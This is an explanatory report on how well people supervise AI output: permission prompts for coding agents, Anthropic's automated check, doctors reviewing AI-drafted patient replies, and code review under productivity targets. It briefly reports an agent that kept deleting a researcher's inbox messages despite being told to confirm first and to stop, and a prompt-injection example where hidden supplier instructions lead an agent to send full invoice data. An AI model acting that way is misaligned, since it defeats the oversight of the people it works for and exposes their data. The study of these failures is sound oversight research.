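### One dangerous command per tester

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

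Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the check allowed. By subtraction, testers and the check both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
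| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to approve every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful. Some of the commands may have been hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

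A good reviewer blocks dangerous commands and allows harmless ones, but the test with dangerous commands measured only the first. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands its check would have blocked in the same sessions. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, the check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. This suggests that the check doesn't interrupt constantly, but it doesn't show whether those blocks were correct.

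### How much of the result is fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue and resembles the way people respond less to security warnings they see repeatedly.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others from the start, for example because they clicked through prompts faster. Even with random timing, the lower rate could partly reflect a reasonable expectation that, after 50 harmless requests, the next one would be harmless too.

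Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the low refusal rate. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143. Most of the approvals must have another explanation, such as habits from earlier work, difficulty recognising the danger, or a belief that nothing bad could happen.

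The last of these probably mattered, because the testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had no files to lose if they approved a command to delete files. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of those asked about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

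People refuse unsafe requests far more often when reviewing is their main task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, and refused 45% of the unsafe ones when shown an ordinary prompt. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and had to notice one bad request among many good ones. Their 13.6% refusal rate is probably closer to what happens in real work, but neither figure reliably estimates how often developers would refuse a dangerous command on a project they care about.

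Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. The result shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small flaws in the design to explain. But the company chose what counted as dangerous and which comparisons to report.

### What developers say about time and fatigue

Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they handle permission prompts. Of the 107 people who answered this part of the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. People could choose more than one answer. Most (76.6%) said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

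There is much less evidence on deadlines than on repeated prompts. One interviewee admitted to approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something", and another complained of having to click "every 10 seconds". In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined these three causes, so how much each contributed is unknown. Neither this study nor Anthropic's experiment varied how much time people had.

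Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool that learns from past approvals would turn lapses of attention into permanent rules if it treated every click as a preference. Someone who has allowed a type of command 50 times may want the agent to run it freely, or they may have been tired or running late.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who review code carefully are also more careful with permission prompts. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

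The 61% is higher than it would be for any single type of action, because the survey listed seven types and counted anyone who chose at least one. For individual types, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. If 30% of people did this for each type, independently of the others, 92% would do it for at least one. The actual figure for all respondents was only 64%, so the same people tended to do it for several types. This fits a general habit, although some respondents may just have given similar answers down the whole list.

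Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who use agents for more ambitious work may both hear about more problems and face more prompts, so the difference doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

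Wu and colleagues suggest that commands are harder to review than code. Developers can reread code, but to answer a permission prompt they have to predict a command's effects before it runs, in the middle of another task. Some of those effects never appear in the code. For four of the seven types of action, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve an action without scrutiny, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

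The developers described their own habits, and the survey doesn't show how many of their approvals without close reading were mistakes. Approving a familiar, low-risk command this way can be sensible.

### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

Users seem to change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that more experienced Claude Code users let it run without approvals more often, but also interrupted it more often. According to The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps.

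This could mean that experienced users have replaced approval with close monitoring. But we would expect some increase in interruptions even if they paid no more attention than before, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing its next step and have to interrupt it instead. The Decoder also points out that the increase was small. And the experienced users are those who kept using the tool, so they may have differed from those who gave up.

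Interrupting an agent works best when a mistake develops slowly, such as when the agent has misunderstood the task, and is less useful against a command that deletes a database in a second. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

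### Better prompts or automated review

Few people defend asking users to approve command after command, but there is less agreement on what should replace it. One proposal is to ask users less often and show them more information each time. The other is to leave routine review to an automated check.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its automated check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on the same plans the following week. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Users and administrators can change the setting, but many people will probably keep it, as they do with other defaults.

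Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic cites real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that the agent had done serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions.

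One argument for better permission prompts is that current ones can leave out information users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and users can't find out what that code does by reading the prompt more carefully.

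Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information in the prompt helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so an ordinary prompt shows nothing wrong. The most detailed prompt quoted the user's original instruction and showed that the attachment came from the full invoice rows.

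They gave each of four designs to a different group of 20 people.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

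Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals by about eight more percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase.

People took about 17 seconds longer to answer the better prompt than the ordinary one, which adds up to 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts. The better prompt also led people to refuse 14% of harmless requests. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, a reviewer with these rates would stop seven or eight of the dangerous requests and about 140 harmless ones. People would probably refuse less often if unsafe requests were rare. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit would remain in that case, because half of its requests were unsafe and each person saw only 12.

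Detailed prompts are therefore practical only if there are few of them. Yan's experiment gives little support to advocates' hope that showing fewer prompts will also make people pay more attention to each one. The 113 participants, who came from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

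People who had to approve each of eighteen actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In another group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and asked people about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group was no more likely to refuse those seven, blocking 53.9%, even though it saw fewer prompts and most of them deserved a refusal. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting hundreds of prompts to ten could still make a difference. Some people may also have been happy to have the extra action done. In the group asked about every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

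A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask each time. The group chose to be asked in 114 of its 140 rules. Writing their own rules did not make users stricter when prompted, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked about every action.

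Other designs are meant to limit the damage when people click without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks*, "Always Allow" covers only a narrow set of actions, such as those on a particular resource, so a careless click grants less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes holding back an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed them all together at the end. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a password. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less input from users and the agent succeeded just as often. That result doesn't show whether people would review one long list of changes more carefully than many short prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large changes across several files hard to review.

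Wu and colleagues recommend something close to a combination of the two approaches. Low-risk actions would go ahead, risky ones would need approval, and some would never be allowed. People would then see only the prompts that most needed their judgement, but they would never see risky actions that the system had wrongly classed as safe. In Anthropic's experiment, the check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that automated review is better than constant approvals but draws attention to this 11%. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

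Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on. In the experiment, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while the check caught 89%, but those people were paid testers. An engineer watching a few changes to a live system has far more to lose and knows what the changes are supposed to do. The advice is sensible if those differences make engineers much better reviewers, which the experiment did not test.

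## Drafted replies to patients and pre-filled data

Doctors answering their patients have expertise and real stakes, which might make them better reviewers than Anthropic's paid testers were. Many now open a message on a patient portal, the secure website where patients write to their clinic, and find an AI draft already in the space for the reply. They can keep it, edit it or replace it.

### Four errors in 18 drafts

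Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors review such drafts in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error, and only one dealt with all four.

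Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes errors in four drafts. One misspelled a medication name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes acid build up in the blood. The condition can cause vomiting and stomach pain, and it can kill without prompt treatment. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged this error. A family that trusted such a reply might keep the child at home instead of seeking emergency care.

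Advice about stomach viruses can be accurate and still be the wrong reply, so a physician who checked this draft sentence by sentence might have found nothing to correct. But this difficulty doesn't explain all the misses, because at least 13 physicians also missed the misspelled medication, which they could have spotted without making a diagnosis. In the emissions experiment, by contrast, people caught slips far more often than conceptual errors.

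Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). If that range applies to each error, seven to nine physicians sent each draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft without adequately fixing the mistake. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would therefore overestimate how much checking physicians did.

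Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. This is plausible, but the simulation can't separate the possible causes. It had no group that wrote replies without drafts, so nobody knows how many physicians would have recognised the child's condition unaided. It also didn't vary time pressure, so it can't show whether more time would have helped. The patients were fictitious, which may have made the physicians less careful.

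### What doctors write without a draft

A smaller experiment did include answers written from scratch. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three different doctors answered each question. One wrote from scratch, one edited a GPT-4o draft by hand, and one told the AI how to revise its draft. All the screens showed a timer, so the experiment compared ways of writing, not levels of time pressure.

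| | From scratch | Draft edited by hand | Draft edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Harmful answers out of 144, as rated by other doctors | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Doctors who didn't know how their colleagues had written the answers rated those based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. Some of the difference in completeness probably comes from length, since the answers written from scratch were about a quarter as long. Still, the result shows why the missing group in the physicians' simulation matters. Doctors working alone also make mistakes, so taking the drafts away would not necessarily have made the replies safer. However, standard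 answers suit common questions about cataract surgery but not a sick child's symptoms.

The averages imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they could edit by hand but left unchanged. That is long enough to read a question and an answer of about 60 words, although doctors may have clicked through some drafts very quickly.

Some doctors disagreed with a draft but left it unchanged. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept the AI's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". He judged the draft before accepting it, but because an answer was already in the box, he was deciding whether it was bad enough to change rather than what to tell the patient, so the draft had to meet a lower standard. Another doctor worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

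### How often clinicians use the drafts

The eye doctors left three-quarters of the hand-editable drafts unchanged. In real clinics, staff mostly don't use the drafts. During a five-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in the summer of 2023, 162 clinicians started from the AI's draft in an average of 20% of replies where one was available. The share across all such replies was about one in seven, because heavy users of the message system tended to use drafts less. Clinicians didn't save time, but those who answered surveys before and after the pilot reported less exhaustion and a lighter mental load afterward.

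Later figures from New York are similar. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a large health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the AI. The AI drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so staff had more text to look through. Turnaround was 6.76% faster with drafts, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

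A Dutch hospital appears to be an exception. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of the replies, but only 43% of those, or about 25% of all replies, kept more than a tenth of the draft by the researchers' main measure of matching words. That measure may be too strict, because by a second measure the replies below the cut-off had a median overlap of 58% with the draft, compared with 16% for replies that began from a blank page. Clinicians therefore probably made real use of a draft in 25% to 58% of replies.

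Use of the drafts also varied by department, from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, although the AI had the same instructions in every department. Some kinds of question may be easier to draft replies to than others. The hospital didn't ask clinicians why they used or ignored the drafts.

Clinicians may ignore a draft that differs too much from what they want to say. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn an AI draft into the reply a clinician had written to the same message. On 300 real messages, drafts from three small models without special adaptation contained an average of 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Larger models may do better, and a draft can be good without matching a particular clinician's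 reply.

The models had particular trouble asking patients for more information. If a message could describe either a minor illness or an emergency, a draft that gives advice straight away may look finished even though the clinician still needs to ask the patient a question.

Drafts also take time to read. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to read before starting their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who chose a blank page. They then spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for the blank-page group. The total time was almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, also associated drafts with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in reply times.

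These clinics' data are from 2023 and 2024, and the Stanford and Dutch systems used GPT-4 to draft replies. Drafts from current models may need fewer changes, so clinicians may now use more of them.

### Why clinicians can reject most drafts and still miss errors

A clinician first decides whether a draft is worth starting from, then whether anything in it needs fixing. The rate of use measures only the first decision. A clinician can discard one draft after a glance because it sounds cold or doesn't answer the question, then accept the next because it reads well, even if it leaves out a warning.

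*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of this pattern in messages sent at Stanford between October 2024 and January 2025. Clinicians used 132 of the 1,570 sampled drafts (8.4%). An AI checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft they used and 0.69 per draft they didn't. Faults that were less common in the used drafts included incomplete answers, wrong names, information about the wrong patient and a lack of empathy, most of which are easy to notice.

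Subtler omissions, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were relatively more common in the drafts that clinicians used. Chen and colleagues conclude that obvious flaws deter clinicians from using a draft, while subtle clinical errors go unnoticed. The evidence that subtle errors go unnoticed is thin. The largest increase for any subtle error was 1.1 percentage points, which amounts to one or two errors because the used drafts contained only 36. The checker was also unreliable, assigning exactly the same errors as a physician to only half of the 100 messages both reviewed. The physicians' simulation is better evidence that clinicians miss serious omissions, because Biro and colleagues knew where the errors were.

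Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of how much low use protects patients. At Chen and colleagues' rates, clinicians would use about 84 of every 1,000 drafts, and those 84 would contain about 23 errors. If clinicians missed two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians did in the simulation, about 15 would reach patients. If better drafting raised use to 500 in 1,000 and the error rate per used draft stayed the same, about 90 errors would reach patients, even if clinicians checked as carefully as before.

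These numbers are only illustrative. Many of the errors the checker flagged were milder than those in the simulation, and clinicians who write their own replies make errors too. Chen and colleagues examined the drafts, not the final messages, so their study doesn't show how many errors clinicians fixed before sending. But the example shows why a low rate of use isn't evidence of good checking, since it limits how many drafts reach the second decision without improving that decision.

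### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Screen design may explain part of the gap between the eye doctors and the clinics. At Stanford and the Dutch hospital, clinicians saw the draft and chose with one click whether to start from it or from a blank page. The Dutch system also required them to open a draft before sending it. The eye doctors who edited by hand found the draft already in the text box, so they could submit it without typing but had to delete it to start again. The questions and drafts also differed, and no experiment has compared the two screens with the same messages.

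Small corrections can also take more work than they appear to. One eye doctor found it hard to add a sentence to a draft because it had to match the AI's style and grammar. Three doctors did one of their sessions on a phone, where they had to place the cursor before fixing a word and hold down the delete key to remove a long passage. Timothy Burdick, a physician who worked with Seegmiller and colleagues, says in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that editing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch.

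Doctors who revised drafts by giving instructions took 85 seconds per changed answer, compared with 50 seconds by hand, yet they changed more of the drafts. They also rated this method the least mentally and physically demanding. People may accept a slower way of correcting drafts if it feels easy, but the study had only nine doctors, so the difference in how many drafts they changed could be due to chance.

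In their emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues isolated the effect of making suggestions harder to reject. Everyone could accept a figure with one click, but half of the participants had to type in the right value to reject one. There was no deadline, and the suggestions were otherwise the same, so the difference in what people accepted came from the effort of rejecting, which is r in the rule for when to check.

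The extra step led people to accept more wrong figures but reject fewer correct ones. The resulting two-point gain in accuracy was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.028) but disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

Laziness may be only part of the explanation. Someone who notices two swapped digits can copy the right value from the table in a few seconds, but someone who only suspects that a figure breaks a reporting rule has to work out the right value or accept the figure. The extra step therefore discourages vague objections most, including some that are right. But one correct figure in the experiment looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. For a figure like that, a screen that discourages objections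 makes people more accurate.

Whether the extra step helps overall depends on how many suggestions are wrong. If it raises the share of wrong figures that people accept by u and lowers the share of correct figures they reject by f, accuracy changes by

(1 − e) · f − e · u

where e is the share of suggestions that are wrong. Suppose u is five percentage points and f is ten. With four wrong figures out of seven, as in the part of the experiment that counted towards the results, accuracy rises by about 1.4 points. With one wrong figure in 20, it rises by more than nine.

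A screen can make reviewers more accurate on average, as in the second result, and still leave the organisation worse off, because accuracy counts false alarms and missed errors equally. Among 1,000 figures at that error rate, the extra step would prevent 95 false alarms but let through two or three more errors. If a false alarm wastes one minute and a missed error wastes an hour, the step saves 95 minutes and loses about 150.

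### Early errors, payment and attitudes to AI

Neither three wrong suggestions at the start nor the chance of a bonus made much difference in this experiment. The early errors may have had little effect because participants who missed them had no reason to become suspicious. Feedback combined with payment did help in Shaw and Nave's third study.

As for the bonus, Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. The times fit this explanation. People spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others, far longer than a reflexive click takes. They also spent about as long on tables they got wrong as on those they got right. Reviewers who don't understand the reporting rule won't find the error, even with a bonus or more time.

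Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were sceptical of AI left fewer wrong figures uncorrected, so they were more accurate overall, even after the researchers accounted for demographics and time spent on the task. People who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who were favourable to AI.

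But the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. Their readiness to object helped in this task because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If only one in 20 had been wrong, the extra false alarms could have cancelled out their advantage. An employer who picked sceptical reviewers for a reliable tool might catch more errors but get lower overall accuracy.

Where the extra step of correcting errors is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group only mark figures as right or wrong and another correct those marked wrong. The first group would then do the same amount of work whichever answer it gave. This is practical for emissions figures but harder for patient messages, because the doctor who objects to a draft usually has to write the reply.

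## Output targets and filing deadlines at work

The countdowns and timers in the experiments lasted from ten seconds to 20 minutes. Pressure at work can last for days or months, which gives people and companies time to change how they check output, or to stop checking some of it. Researchers can't easily assign that kind of pressure at random, so the evidence comes from company records, open-source projects, a survey and court orders. These sources are closer to ordinary work than a laboratory task is, but they provide much weaker evidence of cause and effect.

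### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity with AI within 12 months. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

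The company reached its target, with monthly pull requests per active developer rising from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Splitting work into smaller pieces, which can also inflate the acceptance rate for code suggestions, doesn't seem to explain the rise, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

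Little of the increase followed directly from the email. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, doubling after about nine months. The target may have mattered mainly because it got people to take up the tools. He and colleagues don't estimate its separate effect, because it applied to everyone from the same date. Their study therefore shows how code review changed at a company that set a target of doubling its code output and met it, but not whether review would have changed in the same way if output had doubled without a target.

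### Twice as many changes per reviewer

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

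Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person, without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that human reviewers commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Most of the additional changes got a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest quickly. The target may have encouraged this, because it counted merged changes and gave no credit for reviewing them.

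A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it, just as a programmer may read a suggestion before pressing Tab. The reviewer may have found nothing to correct, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the point. Company policy also caused some of the decline in human review. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so no person approved those changes. The figures don't separate the effect of this policy from lapses by individual reviewers.

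Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and accounted for their size. After the target was in place, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. They went through the same number of review rounds and were about as likely to have a human reviewer. The extra 20% includes waiting time, so people may not have spent any longer reading.

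Changes that still got a written human review also took longer to merge. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, this threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell. The company recovered its speed by giving fewer changes a careful human review.

### What a revert rate misses

As output grew, reverts (pull requests that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if the unreviewed changes had kept breaking the product, engineers would have had to undo many of them.

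But a revert happens only if someone notices an error, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. The revert rate therefore doesn't count a security hole that nobody has found, an invoice that is wrong by a cent, or code that works today but nobody will understand next year. The rate would also stay flat if human reviewers had never caught many serious errors, in which case the company lost little by using them less. Seeded errors could have distinguished between these possibilities, but the study had none.

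Developers can also repair an error with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of the fixes may have repaired new AI-written code, and others may have cleared a backlog of old bugs.

He and colleagues checked whether the author of a change opened a bug fix in the same code repository within a week. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written change. But they also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests they were just busier. The check didn't count fixes by coworkers, and even a longer version covered only two weeks.

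### Open-source changes merged within hours

Reviewers of open-source software seem to have treated AI-assisted code quite differently. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with an AI agent to human-only ones from the same projects and period. In the table, "owners" are the half of existing contributors who had written the most code, and "newcomers" had written none of the project's existing code. All rows except the last cover only merged pull requests.

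| | Owners, with AI | Owners, human-only | Newcomers, with AI | Newcomers, human-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 1.03 days | 2.32 days | 0.18 days | 3.68 days |
| Average number of comments | 0.68 | 2.58 | 0.18 | 2.99 |
| Average number of reviews | 0.62 | 4.98 | 0.15 | 5.52 |
| No feedback from another person | 61% | 15% | 87% | 23% |
| Share merged | 73% | 90% | 85% | 78% |

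Projects merged newcomers' AI-assisted changes after an average of about four hours. Across all contributors, 79% of merged AI-assisted pull requests had no recorded feedback from anyone but their author, compared with 20% of human-only ones.

Some of this could be because the changes made with AI were easier. A corrected typo needs less discussion than a new feature, and Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI mainly for "low-hanging fruit". They didn't test this idea or compare changes of similar size.

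The difference in difficulty would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If, for example, 90% of merged easy changes and 10% of merged hard ones received no feedback, easy changes would have to make up about 86% of the AI-assisted group but only 12% of the human-only group. The merge rates are mixed evidence that the AI-assisted changes were easier. Projects accepted newcomers' AI-assisted changes more often than their human-only ones, but accepted owners' AI-assisted changes less often.

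Some of the "newcomers" may also have been insiders. The study measured who had written the code just before each project's first AI-assisted pull request, and it treated every username as a separate person. A recently hired employee or a maintainer with a second account would therefore count as a newcomer, and could perhaps merge a change without waiting for anyone. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant factor in whether projects merged them. That result concerns merging, not reviewing, but it shows how misleading a comparison can be if the people who use AI differ from those who don't.

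Reviewers did scrutinize AI code when an agent's own account submitted the pull request. Only 1.3% of these pull requests closed without human feedback, and projects merged 55%. Reviewers may have been less careful when a person submitted the code because they assumed that person had already checked it.

Other studies found much smaller differences. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the review rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others in the public code of 224 organizations. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's in the same projects, but bots did much of the reviewing. A person took part in 42% of reviews of agents' code and 47% of reviews of people's code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*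 (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code.

The 79% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI-assisted code goes unreviewed elsewhere. There is better evidence for a broader decline in reviewing. By June 2026, human comments per line of code in the 224 organizations had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI pull requests and to 46% for other pull requests. Wordier code would lower this measure even if reviewers were just as careful, but the decline in both groups fits what happened at the software company, where reviewers had less time for everything. None of these studies recorded deadlines, so a fast merge isn't evidence that anyone was in a hurry.

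### Lack of time as a reason workers give

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them, for example by checking the AI's answer against another source. They also explained in their own words what stopped them from thinking critically or made it difficult.

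Forty-four people, about one in seven, mentioned a lack of time. One was a sales representative who had to "reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job" and had little time to think about the result. More people mentioned trust in the AI (83), trouble improving its answers (72), trouble judging them (58) or a task that seemed trivial (55). Eleven said that checking wasn't part of their job. One of them wrote marketing copy that another part of the team verified, so an error would have had little consequence for the writer.

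These are self-reports, and the counts include only people who raised each reason unprompted, so more might have agreed that time was a problem if the researchers had asked everyone directly. On the other hand, "I had no time" is a more comfortable answer than "I didn't care" or "I couldn't tell whether it was right". People who never noticed they had skipped a check couldn't explain why. The sample was also young, with 72% of participants under 35.

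In the survey's statistical analysis, each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds that someone reported thinking critically about a task. The analysis didn't include time pressure, so the survey can't show whether confidence or time pressure mattered more.

Someone who accepts an output to meet a single deadline, such as a 30-second countdown, can still check it afterwards, but the sales representative has a new quota every day and may never get around to checking.

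### Court filings with invented quotations

Lawyers who file AI-generated text with invented cases or quotations often have to explain to a judge why they didn't check it, so their reasons are recorded in unusual detail. Several have blamed a lack of time.

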